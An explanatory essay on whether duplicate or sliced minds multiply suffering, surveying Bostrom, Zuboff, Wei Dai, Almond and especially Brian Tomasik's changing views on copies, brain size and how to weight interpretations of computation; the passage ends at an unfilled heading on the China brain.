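# Brian Tomasik and suffering-focused writers on whether duplicate minds multiply suffering

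## Two identical brains in pain

Philosophers disagree about whether copying a mind multiplies what it feels. In the standard case, a brain is in severe pain, and someone builds a second brain that matches it atom for atom and receives the same inputs. Either the world now contains twice as much pain, or it contains the same pain produced by two brains. The case would arise most easily with software, since anyone who could run a conscious program on one computer could also run it on a second.

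Identical copies, or duplicates, are separate physical systems that run the same mental process with the same inputs and have not diverged. If they diverge, for example because one sees a red wall and the other a blue one, they have different experiences and the puzzle largely goes away.

Brian Tomasik writes essays on how to reduce suffering, including that of wild animals, insects and possible digital minds. He has discussed duplicate minds in several pieces since 2009, most of them on his website Reducing Suffering, and his views have changed over that time.

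Tomasik's moral outlook belongs to suffering-focused ethics, a family of views that give special priority to preventing suffering. In *Flavors of Computation Are Flavors of Consciousness*, Tomasik (2014) describes a leaning towards "negative biocentrism", which he models on negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering comes before creating happiness. Anyone with such priorities needs to know how much suffering an outcome contains. The total is usually calculated by aggregation, which means combining the welfare of many individuals into one value, normally by adding. Moral weight is how much each individual, or its suffering, counts in that sum.

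Tomasik is also a functionalist. Functionalists think having a mind depends on what a system's parts do, whatever they are made of, so they can accept a silicon copy of a brain as a mind. Tomasik cares about how a system gets from input to output. A machine that looked up every reply in a giant table might behave just like a person, but he would credit it with a much shallower kind of consciousness at most.

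Tomasik's less familiar commitment is his eliminativism about consciousness. In an essay on the Reducing Suffering website, he holds that there is only physics, and that "conscious" is a label people attach to some physical processes. He compares it with the label "table", which fits some chunks of matter more naturally than others, although none has a further property of tablehood. If he is right, nobody can discover how much a brain suffers the way they can discover its weight. He writes in *Is Brain Size Morally Relevant?*, a Reducing Suffering essay that was online by August 2013 and later revised, that the amount of conscious emotion is "a normatively laden metric that we decide upon".

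### Bostrom's case for Duplication

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the two answers. Duplication is the thesis that two identical conscious brains have two numerically distinct streams of experience, even though the streams are exactly alike. Unification is the opposing thesis that the brains share a single experience with a redundant physical base. Bostrom separates this from the question of how many persons there are. One person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once, or two persons might share one.

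A strict physicalist could object that the physical facts are the same on either description, so the disagreement is only about words. Bostrom replies that the theses have consequences for ethics and the theory of evidence, and that we can't settle those questions by stipulating what words mean.

Suppose someone could copy a brain in severe pain. Under Unification, copying it adds no pain, so a hedonist, who judges acts by pleasure and pain alone, has no reason to object. Torturing a person would likewise add no pain if an exact match for the victim's resulting brain state happened to exist somewhere. Bostrom finds this far-fetched and takes it as a reason to accept Duplication. He is inferring how many experiences exist from a moral judgment, so his argument will persuade only people who already share that judgment.

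Cosmological data available in 2006 suggested that the universe is probably infinite, with infinitely many galaxies and planets. Random local processes have some tiny chance of producing a human brain in any given state, so in an infinite universe every possible human brain state exists somewhere with probability one, whatever anyone does. If Unification is also true, and duplicate brain states produce only one experience, then no one can cause a new pain or pleasure, because each already occurs. An ethics concerned with the experiences our acts bring about would then give us no reason to choose one act over another.

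This is a serious problem for Unification. An infinite universe also creates a problem for Duplication. If infinitely many brains are already in that pain, adding one more leaves the number infinite, so a simple sum does not change. Under Duplication, however, it is still true that this act caused this pain.

Bostrom's argument from evidence does not depend on a moral premise. In a universe big enough for every possible human experience to occur, some observers will mismeasure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation. If the true temperature is 2.7 K, nearly all observers who measure it read 2.7 K, and a few read 3.1 K by some fluke. If the true temperature is 3.1 K, the proportions reverse. This difference in frequency is why a reading of 2.7 K supports the theory that the temperature is about 2.7 K. Under Unification, each fully specific experience occurs exactly once, however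 many brains have it. Experiences of reading 2.7 K are then as common as experiences of reading 3.1 K, whichever temperature is the true one, so the reading is no longer evidence.

Even if there were more possible ways of experiencing a 2.7 K reading than a 3.1 K one, that could not favour one theory over the other, because the number of possible ways would be the same under both.

Bostrom's last argument is that Unification has strange consequences. If it were true, your brain might begin to produce experience at 10:32 tonight, when it enters a state that no other brain anywhere in space or time has been in, and stop at 10:34, when it drifts back into states that some distant brain has already had. Whether a needle in your finger creates any pain would depend on events in galaxies with no causal link to ours. Bostrom allows that a defender of Unification might find other ways to block these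 results, but he thinks they would be less natural than accepting Duplication.

### Zuboff's swapped brains

Bostrom found only one explicit opinion in the earlier literature, that of the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who favoured Unification. Zuboff imagined two identical brains at opposite ends of an operating table, receiving identical sensory inputs. A surgeon swaps small corresponding parts of the brains, one pair at a time, until all the matter has changed places. If you are the brain on the left, no single swap moves you across the table, yet by the end all your original matter is on the right. Zuboff concludes that you must have been on both sides from the start. He then goes much further, claiming that there is only one person in all conscious life, present wherever an experience has the quality of being "mine".

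Bostrom replies that the scenario doesn't undermine Duplication, because at every moment of the surgery there are two working brains, each supporting its own stream of experience. There are two streams whether we say the brains traded places or stayed put and traded matter. The reply seems right on this point, because Zuboff's puzzle concerns where *you* are. Someone who accepted that a single person is at both ends of the table would still have to ask how many pains that person is in.

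### Wei Dai's wager

Unification also draws support from the feeling that spare copies are not worth much. Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Anthropic Trilemma*, asked whether two copies of one program hold twice as much experience or only the same experience. He was mainly interested in what a person about to be copied should expect to see. Wei Dai (2009), in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, then made it a question of value.

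Dai supposes that all of humanity lives in a simulation, and that 100 identical copies of it run in perfect step at different places in the real universe. The organisation paying for the servers is nearly out of money. Under option A it shuts down 99 copies and keeps one running until the universe ends. Under option B it stakes its remaining funds on a fair gamble at 99 to 1. If it wins, all 100 copies continue, and if it loses, they all stop. The expected number of surviving copies is the same:

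- Option A: 1 copy for certain.
- Option B: 0.01 × 100 = 1 copy on average.

A utilitarian who values every copy in full and adds the values up should be indifferent. Dai prefers A, and guesses that most people would. He calls the underlying intuition "identical copy immortality", meaning that extra copies add little value and destroying some of them does little harm as long as one survives. He sees the same intuition in how little we value a future where a misguided AI fills the universe with copies of one blissful mind.

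If *v*(*n*) is the value of *n* running copies and extinction has a value of zero, preferring A implies only that *v*(1) is greater than 0.01 × *v*(100). This means 100 copies are worth less than 100 times as much as one copy, but they could still be worth fifty times as much. People could also prefer A for different reasons. In the discussion under the post, Dai asked whether the preference comes from a partial belief in Unification or from an ethical view that two identical streams of experience are not twice as valuable as one. A commenter suggested risk aversion instead. Another replied that people are averse to risking money because the first hundred dollars do more good than the last hundred, so risk aversion still leaves the declining value of copies unexplained. Someone else pointed out that indifference between A and B would look more reasonable if a richer organisation were certain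 to keep another 50 copies running, which suggests that much of A's appeal comes from a fear of total extinction.

Dai's case is about keeping good lives going, while the copied brain is about adding bad ones. We can test whether the intuition carries over by reversing the wager, so that the 100 copies are in torment. Option A stops 99 of them and leaves one to suffer. Option B gives a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all and a 1 per cent chance that all 100 go on. If the other 99 copies add nothing, B is a hundred times better than A, because it replaces certain torment with a 1 per cent risk of it. On the same assumption, rescuing 99 copies while the hundredth still suffers achieves nothing, and creating 99 more does no harm. People who readily chose A in the original wager may well be reluctant to accept these conclusions.

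Someone could consistently believe that duplicating a good life adds little value but duplicating pain makes things worse. One surviving copy of a good life preserves the memories, the projects, and whatever makes that person irreplaceable, so a second copy is mostly a backup. Pain has no comparable feature that a single instance preserves. In *Lorenzo's Shortform*, Lorenzo quotes a paper on this idea, called "replication futility", which holds that once someone has written Alice's life into the universe, emulating it again adds nothing to the total value. The paper's example is a life that Alice appreciates, and it is much less obvious that repeating her torture would add nothing bad.

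Some people extend the intuition to suffering. One commenter under Dai's post held that torturing 50 copies of a mind is no different from torturing one, because the other copies are redundant information. Another said Bostrom's verdict on torture did not seem obvious at all. Their position is coherent if they believe in Unification, which applies to both pain and pleasure. Someone who only thinks that repetition makes good lives less valuable needs a separate argument for discounting repeated pain.

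### Many worlds

Another objection to ignoring copies comes from quantum mechanics. In the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a measurement happens, each in its own branch of reality. Each branch has a measure, a number that matches the probability the Born rule assigns to that outcome. Defenders of many worlds have to explain why an observer should follow the Born rule when every outcome occurs.

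Some of the more appealing explanations rely on counting. Suppose outcome A has measure 2/3 and outcome B has measure 1/3. An event that makes no difference to the observer, such as one affecting the state of a faraway particle, can split the A branch in two, leaving three branches of measure 1/3 each. By symmetry, the observer should give each branch the same credence, so A, with two of the three branches, gets 2/3. But the observers in the two A branches have exactly the same experience. Someone who refuses to count copies must treat them as one, which leaves one experience of A and one of B, so counting no longer gives the correct probabilities.

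The conflict is real but not decisive, because many worlds does not literally say that more likely outcomes contain more copies of the observer. A believer in Unification could treat measure as basic and care about it while ignoring the number of copies. They would then have to explain why doubling the measure of a painful branch makes things worse when running the same pain on a second computer does not. Tomasik agrees that measure matters. In a February 2015 addition to *Anthropics without Reference Classes*, another Reducing Suffering essay, he argues that we should value outcomes in proportion to their measure, since otherwise no choice matters in a quantum multiverse where everything happens to some degree.

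### Tomasik's position

In an essay written mostly in 2013 for the website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines that doctors make you unconscious, scan your body, build an atom-for-atom copy and lay it on a table like yours. When you wake up, you cannot know whether you are the original or the copy until the doctors tell you. From this he draws the Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability, which holds that if you cannot tell subjectively which of two versions of your brain you are, the two minds deserve equal moral weight. He uses it mainly to argue that the material of a brain is irrelevant. If surgeons replaced your neurons one by one with chips that did the same job, you would notice nothing on waking, so the silicon version counts as much as the biological one.

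For the two brains in pain, the criterion implies only that they have equal moral weight. Suppose the original has weight *w* on its own. Once the copy exists, each brain could have weight *w*, for a total of 2*w*, as Duplication holds, or *w*/2, for a total of *w*, as Unification holds. To conclude that the suffering doubles, we must also assume that the original's weight does not fall when the copy appears.

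Tomasik himself noticed a related gap, which is that anyone who speaks of "not being able to tell which brain you are" has already assumed what "you" are and how many of you there are. He blames the habit of picturing consciousness as a little observer somewhere in the brain, when the sense of self comes from parallel processes with no definite centre.

In July 2016 he added a longer critique, in which he asked what would count as telling yourself apart from another mind. The test might be a correct spoken statement or a button press, but some people with aphasia cannot produce the statement, and some people cannot move. He therefore restated the principle without referring to what a mind can tell. In the new version, you should give "equal weight to all the saliently instantiated versions of your brain", whatever they run on. He included "saliently" because almost any physical process counts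 as an instance of you under some interpretation, that is, some mapping from its physical states to the states of a computation. He conceded that the new version still leaves open what counts as an instance, since a simulation might lack the atomic detail of your brain, and a tiny model might copy only its general behaviour.

Tomasik's restatement grew out of a change in how he used the word "I". The 2015 addition to *Anthropics without Reference Classes* separates two meanings of "you" for someone whose thinking runs on several computers. "You" can mean the atoms and currents in one machine, or the abstract algorithm that all the machines run. Tomasik thinks the algorithm is the more relevant meaning for an agent making choices, because every machine acts on what the algorithm chooses.

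In one example, three uploads, or digital emulations of one person's brain, have not yet opened their eyes. One is in a blue room and two are in red rooms that look exactly alike. On the usual reasoning, each upload is one of three, so its chance of seeing red is two in three. On Tomasik's account, there is no probability to divide among the uploads, because "I" may refer to all three together, and that "I" is in the blue room and the red rooms at once. It can still make a sensible choice if offered a one-dollar bet at even odds that the wall is red. It should accept because it knows that all three uploads will answer alike, so two will win and one will lose.

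Tomasik treats Bostrom's 2.7 K case the same way. He takes "we" to mean all the copies who read 2.7 K, including the freak copies who are deceived, and argues that we do best to act as if the reading is correct. The well-informed copies will then do useful things, while the freak copies soon vanish and lose little by being wrong. If this works, we can act on a measurement without first counting experiences, which somewhat weakens Bostrom's argument from evidence against Unification. But Tomasik gives only a practical reason to act on 2.7 K, and no reason to think it more probable.

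Now suppose that waking up hurts. All three uploads think "I am in pain", and on the shared reading that is one thought about one algorithm. There could still be more than one pain, just as "the family has flu" refers to one family but leaves open how many people are ill. Tomasik used the shared "I" to explain choice, and we can still count sufferers using his other meaning of "you", the individual machine. He also advises an agent to weigh the combined effects of a choice on all its instances, as in the bet, where two wins outweigh one loss. That suggests counting by instance, but it is advice about how to choose and leaves open how much suffering there is.

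Readers have to infer Tomasik's answer on identical copies from passages like these and a few dated remarks, which lean toward counting copies separately. In his forum thread *Sentience and brain size* (Tomasik, 2009), he wrote in October 2010 that he probably did want to care more about an algorithm when more hardware runs it, though his intuitions were "still fuzzy". In June 2012 he added that he might "bite the bullet" and say that dividing one mind into two doubles the moral weight. Elsewhere he rejects the researcher Paul Christiano's proposal to give minds less weight when it takes a longer description to locate them, because he feels that the same computation should count equally wherever it is. He also describes a biological brain and its emulation as two different physical processes with a morally important similarity, and says it would not be wrong to weight them unequally.

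Tomasik would most likely count the copied brain's pain as additional suffering. His eliminativism supports this view because it leaves no separate experience for two brains to share, only two physical processes of a kind he cares about. It also means he can't call Unification false in the way Bostrom does. On Tomasik's view, a person who cares about each kind of suffering only once, however often it occurs, has made a different moral choice but no factual mistake.

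## One computer sliced into two

If copying a brain in pain creates a second pain, as Duplication holds, the second pain must begin at some point during the copying. Bostrom looked for that point by imagining one computer that gradually becomes two. It has copper wires, and it runs a conscious mind together with the virtual world the mind lives in, so no outside event can make the eventual copies diverge. He takes each wire through four steps:

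1. Electrical signals pass along the wire as the program runs.
2. An imaginary plane runs lengthwise down the middle of the wire. No current happens to cross it.
3. A thin sheet of insulator goes in where the plane was.
4. Someone cuts through the insulator and moves the two halves of the wire far apart.

The same steps split the memory and the logic gates, the small components that combine signals. This leaves two computers running the same program. Signal strength doesn't affect the computation, but Bostrom adjusts the power supply so that each computer has the same current and voltage as the original.

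Imagining a plane changes nothing, so the second mind cannot appear at step 2. Step 4 only moves apart two circuits that already work independently. That leaves the insertion of the insulator, even though it stops no current that was flowing. Before the insulator went in, a blockage in the upper half of a wire would have sent current around it through the lower half. Afterwards the halves have no such link, and each would go on computing with its own inputs even if those inputs differed. Bostrom concludes that the number of minds depends partly on counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. He reaches the same conclusion using the philosopher Klein's account of computation, which relies on the dispositions of a system's parts. The two halves of a wire have no separate dispositions to conduct or block a signal until an insulator separates them.

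### Fractions of a mind

The insulation could also be added one component at a time. At first, each gate becomes two smaller gates side by side, whose outputs merge again before the next gate. A single gate is far too simple to have experiences, so splitting it adds no experience. As the insulated stretches get longer, one eventually becomes large enough, and stays separate for long enough, that it would have produced some experience by itself. Bostrom holds that this fragment of experience now exists twice, while the rest still exists once.

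He gets a stranger result by putting a very thin, leaky insulator everywhere and slowly thickening it. He models the leak as a probability *P* that a signal can cross at any moment. The computer is whole when *P* is 1 and fully divided when *P* is 0. In between, the halves will usually interfere with each other, but in a very lucky run every crossing point would stay closed, and the halves would behave just like two separate computers. Whether they count as two depends on how reliable a system has to be before it carries out a computation rather than mimicking one by accident.

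A single computer with unreliable parts raises the same problem. Suppose each gate gives the right output 99 per cent of the time. The chance of a thousand correct outputs in a row is about 1 in 23,000, but the computer could by chance complete a run of a conscious program without an error. Now imagine the same error-free run on less and less reliable gates, until their outputs are random. The reliable computer carries out the program and the random one does not. Bostrom thinks it implausible that experience would vanish at some exact level of reliability, so he concludes that the quantity of experience falls smoothly. A system might then produce 0.85 of a mind, though this figure is only an illustration, and he gives no formula for calculating the quantity of experience from the reliability of the gates.

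A person with 0.85 of a pain would not feel it as milder. On Bostrom's account, there is less pain in the same sense that there is less when one person has a headache than when two people have identical ones. He allows that we might instead call it indeterminate whether the unreliable computer runs the program at all. Fractions would then be a way of making a vague concept more precise. The difficulty arises even with only one computer, so rejecting Duplication doesn't remove it.

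Fractional minds fit badly with Tomasik's Criterion of Subjective Indistinguishability. Someone with 0.85 of a pain could not tell it from a whole one, so the criterion would give both the same weight. Bostrom's view also makes the amount of pain depend on errors the gates could have made but didn't, so anyone who thinks only actual events can cause pain will probably reject his view.

### The dilemma

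Tomasik sets out two possibilities in his Reducing Suffering essay on brain size. Suppose the original computer is in pain and its suffering has weight *w*. If slicing doubles the suffering, each half has weight *w*, and inserting a sheet of insulator has created a second sufferer. If slicing adds nothing, each half has weight *w*/2. But each half runs the same program as the original, only with thinner wires, so the original must have counted for twice as much as either half because of its size.

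A 2022 version of the puzzle makes the first result harder to accept. It involves a computer that runs on water, in which a stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe for 0, and the gates work by letting streams collide or pass. Pressing a button slides a thin sheet through every pipe and gate, dividing the flow along its length. Food colouring put in one half doesn't reach the other. Pressing the button again pulls the sheet out, and the two computers become one without anyone having added material or rebuilt anything.

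If each separate computer has its own pain, ten rounds of slicing turn one victim into 1,024, and pulling out the sheets removes 1,023 of them. For someone who wants to reduce suffering, doing so would be a huge improvement, though no victim would feel any relief beforehand. Real pipes can only get so thin, which limits the number of cuts, but the puzzle arises with the first cut.

Paul Almond, who wrote a series of online articles about minds and their hardware between 2003 and 2007, accepts the other result. Reducing Suffering quotes him as saying that the more redundancy the material running a mind has, the more value we should assign to that mind. A thick wire is redundant because a thinner one would carry the same signal.

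Almond argues from probability. Suppose a billion computers run the same simulation of you, in which you are about to see a red ball, and one computer runs a simulation in which you will see a blue one. Almond thinks you should expect red. He treats redundancy inside a single machine similarly, as giving more ways to find you in the hardware, and he accepts that a mind with less redundancy would feel no different. His view about what to expect is plausible for separate computers, but it takes a further argument to show that the probability of finding yourself in a simulation determines how much pain there is, and another to show that a wire nobody has split should count as many wires.

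Weighing minds by what they run on could also change how much we care about digital suffering. In *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, Leuenberger (2021) argues that two minds can function the same way but differ in their expected quantity of experience, and that a realistic digital emulation would be orders of magnitude less conscious than the biological brain. If he is right, a simulated torture would usually contain far less suffering than the same torture in a living brain, even if both victims behaved identically.

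In an online debate about the water computer, one commenter said we could count causally separate instances, in which case slicing adds a mind. Alternatively, the commenter said, we could weigh minds by some amount of substrate that slicing preserves, such as the volume of water or the number of particle-level processes playing the relevant role. The table compares these two methods with Unification, starting from one computer whose pain has a weight of 1 and assuming that half the water is enough to keep the program running.

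| What someone does | Count separate instances | Weigh the substrate | Unification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices the computer in half | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Drains half the water without slicing | 1 | ½ | 1 |
| Builds a second computer of the same size | 2 | 2 | 1 |

Under both of the commenter's methods, therefore, an ordinary copy of a brain in pain doubles the suffering. The methods differ only in whether slicing a computer in two counts as making a copy that does this.

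One objection to counting instances is that slicing the computer and then draining one half would destroy a mind, while draining half the water without slicing it first would destroy nothing, even though the same water is left. The commenter replies that the extra half accumulates experience the longer it stays separate. If someone drains it immediately after slicing, it has experienced almost nothing, so the two procedures are nearly equal. This is a good reply if we care about the total amount of experience. It is less helpful to someone who thinks killing is bad in itself, though that concern matters less for a mind in constant pain. The commenter once favoured weighing the substrate, but came to suspect that this approach tries to make something inherently vague too precise.

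Unification seems to escape the dilemma while both halves run the same computation, since they share one pain however thick the wires are. But if any difference between the computations creates a second experience, a tiny disturbance in one half would still create a second victim. Unification could also have disturbing implications. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are suffering in slightly different ways. Nudging their mental states until they matched exactly would leave one experience of suffering instead of three, and it might even be worth increasing the pain of whoever suffers least to achieve this.

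### Tomasik's answers from 2009 on

Tomasik came to the problem through insects. In the May 2009 post that began his Felicifia forum thread, he considered whether the capacity to suffer grows with brain size. The idea surprised him, because his own consciousness felt all or nothing. The answer would greatly affect how much insect suffering counts. He estimated that there are 10¹⁸ insects. If they had a 10 per cent chance of being able to suffer at all, and suffered a thousandth as intensely as we do, they would count for as much as 10¹⁴ humans, compared with the roughly 10¹⁰ alive. Without the discount for intensity, the figure would be 10¹⁷.

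That July, a friend asked Tomasik whether opening two copies of a text file on two computers was different from opening one copy on a computer with twice the voltage. He cited Bostrom's paper as suggesting that the two were equivalent. This misreads Bostrom, who holds that there is only one mind until the insulator goes in, whatever the current. The misreading mattered because Tomasik gave Bostrom's thought experiments as a reason for his October 2010 leaning towards hardware.

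By February 2012 he was leaning the other way, towards accepting that dividing the same neural tissue between two brains doubles the suffering. He still hadn't decided whether brain size matters at all, and in a June 2012 note he said only that he might accept the doubling. Both times he pointed out that consciousness isn't conserved the way mass and energy are. Matter that feels nothing can become sentient when arranged in the right way, so rearranging a mind could create more suffering too. This answers the objection that slicing adds no material, but it gives no positive reason to think the suffering doubles.

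In May 2013 Tomasik said that brain size was the moral question he was most uncertain about. He cared about an organism's unified response to pain, which seemed not to depend on how big its brain was. But he was troubled by slime moulds, which live as single cells when food is plentiful and gather into one moving body when it runs short. If the cells were sentient, counting organisms would mean that they mattered a great deal while separate but only as much as one individual after they fused. That felt wrong to him, though something similar happens when someone pulls the sheet out of the water computer.

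Carl Shulman, a researcher who debated the question with him, suggested giving some value to both organisms and neural tissue. Let *X* be the value of each separate organism and *Y* the value of each small neural structure. If *N* structures make up *Z* organisms, the total is:

*ZX* + *NY*

Dividing one brain into two raises the total from *X* + *NY* to 2*X* + *NY*. If *X* and *Y* are both 1 and the brain has a million structures, the total goes from 1,000,001 to 1,000,002, so the division hardly matters. Shulman concluded that the total will roughly follow the amount of neural tissue unless we begin with an extreme ratio of *X* to *Y*. Tomasik replied that choosing similar values for *X* and *Y* simply assumes that tissue will dominate. The number of organisms would have a real influence only if *X* were about as large as the value of all the tissue in an average organism. If *X* is a million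 in this example, dividing the brain raises the total by half, from two million to three million. The formula clarifies the disagreement but doesn't determine the right values for *X* and *Y*.

Tomasik is more definite about wires than about brains. In *Which Computations Do I Care About*, the 2013 Reducing Suffering essay that sets out his criterion, he says that doubling the thickness of an electronic brain's wires would not matter if the algorithm stayed the same, because the mind inside could not tell. In his essay on brain size, he describes Bostrom's conclusion correctly and says he "may agree" with it, which would mean that wire size is irrelevant or nearly so.

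He also explains there why a thick wire isn't more valuable now just because it could be sliced. A computer built from Lego could in principle become millions of tiny computers if someone rearranged its atoms. Similarly, a universe in which one small creature stubs its toe could become one where vast numbers of creatures do, yet nobody thinks the single stubbed toe is an astronomical disaster. Reducing Suffering describes this as the distinction between "what could be and what is". This is a strong answer to anyone who values thick wires because they could run more minds, but it doesn't refute someone who thinks the extra copper already adds experience.

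### What this means for large brains

Even if physical size is irrelevant, a large brain might count for more because it does more. Shulman pointed to split-brain patients, whose hemispheres can respond separately. Each hemisphere receives roughly half of the pain signals but responds just as strongly, which suggests that a large brain might contain several smaller sufferers. Tomasik doubts that they would all suffer at once. When a rat injures itself, many of its brain's subsystems may keep passing along information as usual, whereas an injured insect with a brain the size of one such subsystem would respond with its whole brain.

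He illustrates this in Reducing Suffering by treating a human brain of about 10¹¹ neurons as a million "insects" with 10⁵ neurons each. Suppose that 100,000 of them are ordinarily suffering, and that the number rises to 200,000 when someone punches the person in the face. The punch has made only 100,000 more of the million "insects" suffer.

The comparison changes if we look at a whole life. Over ten ordinary minutes, a real insect that suffers a tenth of the time has one minute of suffering, while the million parts of the human brain together have a million minutes. In this example, creating a human adds suffering in proportion to brain size, but injuring one adds less than that.

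Tomasik calls these examples contrived and says other assumptions would give other results. He also cares more about a real insect than about an equally large part of a human brain, because the insect can do more on its own. He suggests that the suffering from an injury grows with the number of parts to the power 5/6, since a million to that power is 100,000. But a single case cannot establish an exponent. If a punch always made an extra tenth of the parts suffer, the result for a million parts would still be 100,000, but suffering would grow in direct proportion to brain size.

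For whole animals he tries a simpler rule, which gives a brain of *n* neurons a weight of *n*^α, where α is between 0 and 1. A human has about 100,000 times as many neurons as a cockroach, but he feels that a human matters at most 100 times as much. Setting α to 2/5 gives that ratio:

(10⁵)^(2/5) = 10² = 100

Reducing Suffering describes this as a quick approximation that leaves out, among other things, the size of the brain regions involved in pleasure and pain. Tomasik also chose the exponent to match his intuition, so the formula can't be evidence for that intuition.

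Tomasik imagines a mad scientist who moves half of your brain into another body and helps both halves adapt, so that two people wake up. He suspects most people would say that the two deserve more concern than the original person, though perhaps not exactly twice as much. With α at 2/5, the rule gives two brains of *n*/2 neurons a combined weight about 1.5 times that of the original. Bostrom's insulator instead splits every component, leaving each half with as many working parts as before. If we count each half-neuron as a neuron, the weight doubles under the same rule.

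## Counting the minds in one physical system

Slicing a computer in two creates a second sufferer only if each half runs the painful program, and copying a brain adds pain only if the copy computes what the original did. Counting copies therefore requires saying which program each piece of matter runs. Tomasik thinks physics alone does not settle this. Its equations describe what every particle does, but the computation the particles carry out depends on which symbols we take their physical states to represent.

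### Five gas molecules and a wall

Tomasik's simplest example uses a Turing machine, an idealised computer with a head that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. At each step, a rule takes the machine's internal state and the symbol under the head, and determines what the head writes, which way it moves and which state the machine enters next. If only three squares have anything on them, five numbers describe the whole machine: the three symbols, the internal state and the position of the head.

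Tomasik then uses five drifting gas molecules to represent those five numbers. He considers them at three moments and assigns a meaning to each molecule's position at each moment. For example, if molecule 3 is at the point (2.402347, 4.12384, 0.283001), that position means that the third square contains a 0. With fifteen such assignments, the gas can be interpreted as carrying out three steps of the Turing machine. Any other five molecules would also work, with a different list of meanings.

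The philosopher John Searle similarly claimed that the wall behind him has so many moving molecules that some pattern among them matches the structure of WordStar, an early word processor. By the same reasoning, some pattern matches the program of a brain in severe pain. If every mapping counted equally, building a second such brain would hardly matter, because every wall would already contain that pain. The writer Paul Almond thinks even a single electron could run any algorithm under a complex enough interpretation. Tomasik is not convinced, because an implementation normally needs a separate physical state for each state of the computation.

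The operations of an ordinary computer can also be interpreted in more than one way. A machine that turns 0001 and 0001 into 0010 seems to be adding 1 and 1. If we read the digits from right to left, it turns 8 and 8 into 4, and if we swap the meanings of 0 and 1, it turns 14 and 14 into 13.

This kind of ambiguity could affect whether we think a program is suffering. In another of Tomasik's examples, an artificial agent takes an action, receives the signals 0011, 0110 and 0111, and keeps taking the action. It then receives 1111, 1011 and 1000, and avoids the action from then on. Read as plain binary numbers, the second set is 15, 11 and 8, which would be larger rewards than the first. In two's complement, a common way of writing negative numbers in binary, the second set is −1, −5 and −8. Tomasik prefers this reading because it explains why the agent stopped.

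### Tomasik's weights

Instead of choosing one interpretation, Tomasik proposes using all of them and giving the better ones more weight. Let *p* be a physical system and *i* an interpretation of it. Then *c*(*p*,*i*) is the computation that *p* carries out under *i*, *V*(*c*) is the moral value of a computation, and *w*(*p*,*i*,*c*) is the weight of the interpretation. The value of the system is:

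value of *p* = Σᵢ *V*(*c*(*p*,*i*)) × *w*(*p*,*i*,*c*(*p*,*i*))

For each system, the weights add up to 1. Here is an example with invented numbers, for a computer with only three possible readings:

| Reading | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mind in severe pain | −100 | 0.90 | −90 |
| A program that feels nothing | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| A mind in mild discomfort | −10 | 0.01 | −0.1 |
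| Total | | 1 | −90.1 |

A second, identical computer also has a value of −90.1, so the two total −180.2. The −90.1 expresses how much someone with these weights cares about each computer. The calculation resembles an expected value, and Tomasik says the weights are probabilities "in some sense", but he does not think there is a hidden fact about which reading is correct.

He suggests several grounds for assigning weights, beginning with simplicity. If *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that translates the system's physical states into the states of the computation, a reading's weight could be proportional to 2^(−*K*). A normal computer uses the same voltages for 0 and 1 throughout, so its mapping is short. A mapping for the wall has to specify the meaning of each molecule separately, so the mapping itself contains the complexity of the computation. If one reading of a system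 needs 100 more bits than another, its weight is smaller by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

The penalty is much smaller for short computations. Three steps on five molecules need only fifteen assignments, while a second of a brain's activity would need vastly more. Simplicity also favours trivial programs. Any object implements a machine that moves from one state to another, if we call everything before noon the first state and everything after noon the second. Tomasik could say that such programs have almost no value, or accept that they matter enormously because there are so many of them. The second option would support concern about suffering in fundamental physics.

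Another objection, from the philosopher David Chalmers, is that the match between the wall's molecules and the program is unreliable because it depends on the exact conditions at the time. With a slight disturbance, a state that led to *b* might have led to *c* instead, whereas a real computer would still have reached *b*.

Chalmers also requires counterfactual robustness, meaning that the system would have followed the right branch of the program if its input had been different. Tomasik illustrates this with a joke program in which Santa Claus comes to New York if London is windy, and the Earth goes round the sun if London is calm. On a calm day, the world does what the program requires. But Santa would not have come if it had been windy, so the interpretation of the world as running this program gets a low weight.

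Tomasik is willing to count robustness in a reading's favour, but doubts that it is essential. Suppose a Python program is conscious when it runs on input *X*. Since we know the input, we can replace the variables with the values they will take and delete every branch that *X* never reaches. The shortened program does almost the same work on *X*. If robustness were essential, deleting instructions that were never going to run would make the program less conscious. The example assumes that the computer doesn't run branches in advance and discard the wrong ones. The example also counts against Bostrom's conclusion from the insulator experiment that the number of minds depends partly on what would have happened.

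Tomasik also considers using Bayes' theorem to set the weights. An interpretation would get a high weight if it was simple and accurately predicted the system's physical behaviour. But with enough data, the laws of physics would probably get the highest weight, and they describe every particle without referring to pain. So we have to add our own preference for higher-level descriptions when we set the weights.

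Almond reached a similar proposal independently. In the comments on steven0461's post *Taking Occam Seriously* (2009), he argued that a mind has less "measure" the harder it is to find, because a smaller share of all possible search programs would find it. A commenter replied that an interpreter for random motion must keep growing as the program runs, and that once it is longer than the program, the interpreter is doing the computation itself. Almond answered that this cut-off is arbitrary. If a mind corresponds to a program of 10²¹ bits, it would be odd for it to exist when an interpreter of 10²¹ bits can find it and to vanish when the interpreter needs one more bit. This is an argument against a sharp boundary, but it is compatible with giving the wall almost no weight.

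### Where one system ends

The step from −90.1 to −180.2 assumes that the two computers are separate systems. We could also treat them as one system, whose weights again add up to 1. Its value could still be about −90 if we read it as one painful program on duplicated hardware, but is about −180 if we read it as two runs of the program and value each run separately. The formula gives a value for any system we put into it, but doesn't determine how to divide things into systems. Dividing a wall into a thousand bricks could similarly raise the total, because each brick would get a full set of weights.

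In *Are algorithms always arbitrary?*, Percy (2024) describes three arbitrary choices in saying what a system computes: where to draw its boundary, which features are its inputs and outputs, and what the states of those features mean. To illustrate the first, he imagines a blind person typing a question into a laptop. A robot reads the question off the screen, works out the answer and says it aloud. For the user, the laptop and robot form one computer, though someone watching the screen might see two. We also can't find the boundary by looking for a causally isolated system, since practically everything interacts with its surroundings.

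Someone who accepts Unification, and so doesn't count copies separately, still has to say when two runs are the same. Almond's comments show how hard that is. One computer might represent a digit with 11.964 volts and another with 11.985. We usually ignore the difference, but we could also describe the machines as running different programs, each of which simulates a computer with particular voltages. We could even include the room around each machine in its program.

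### The China brain

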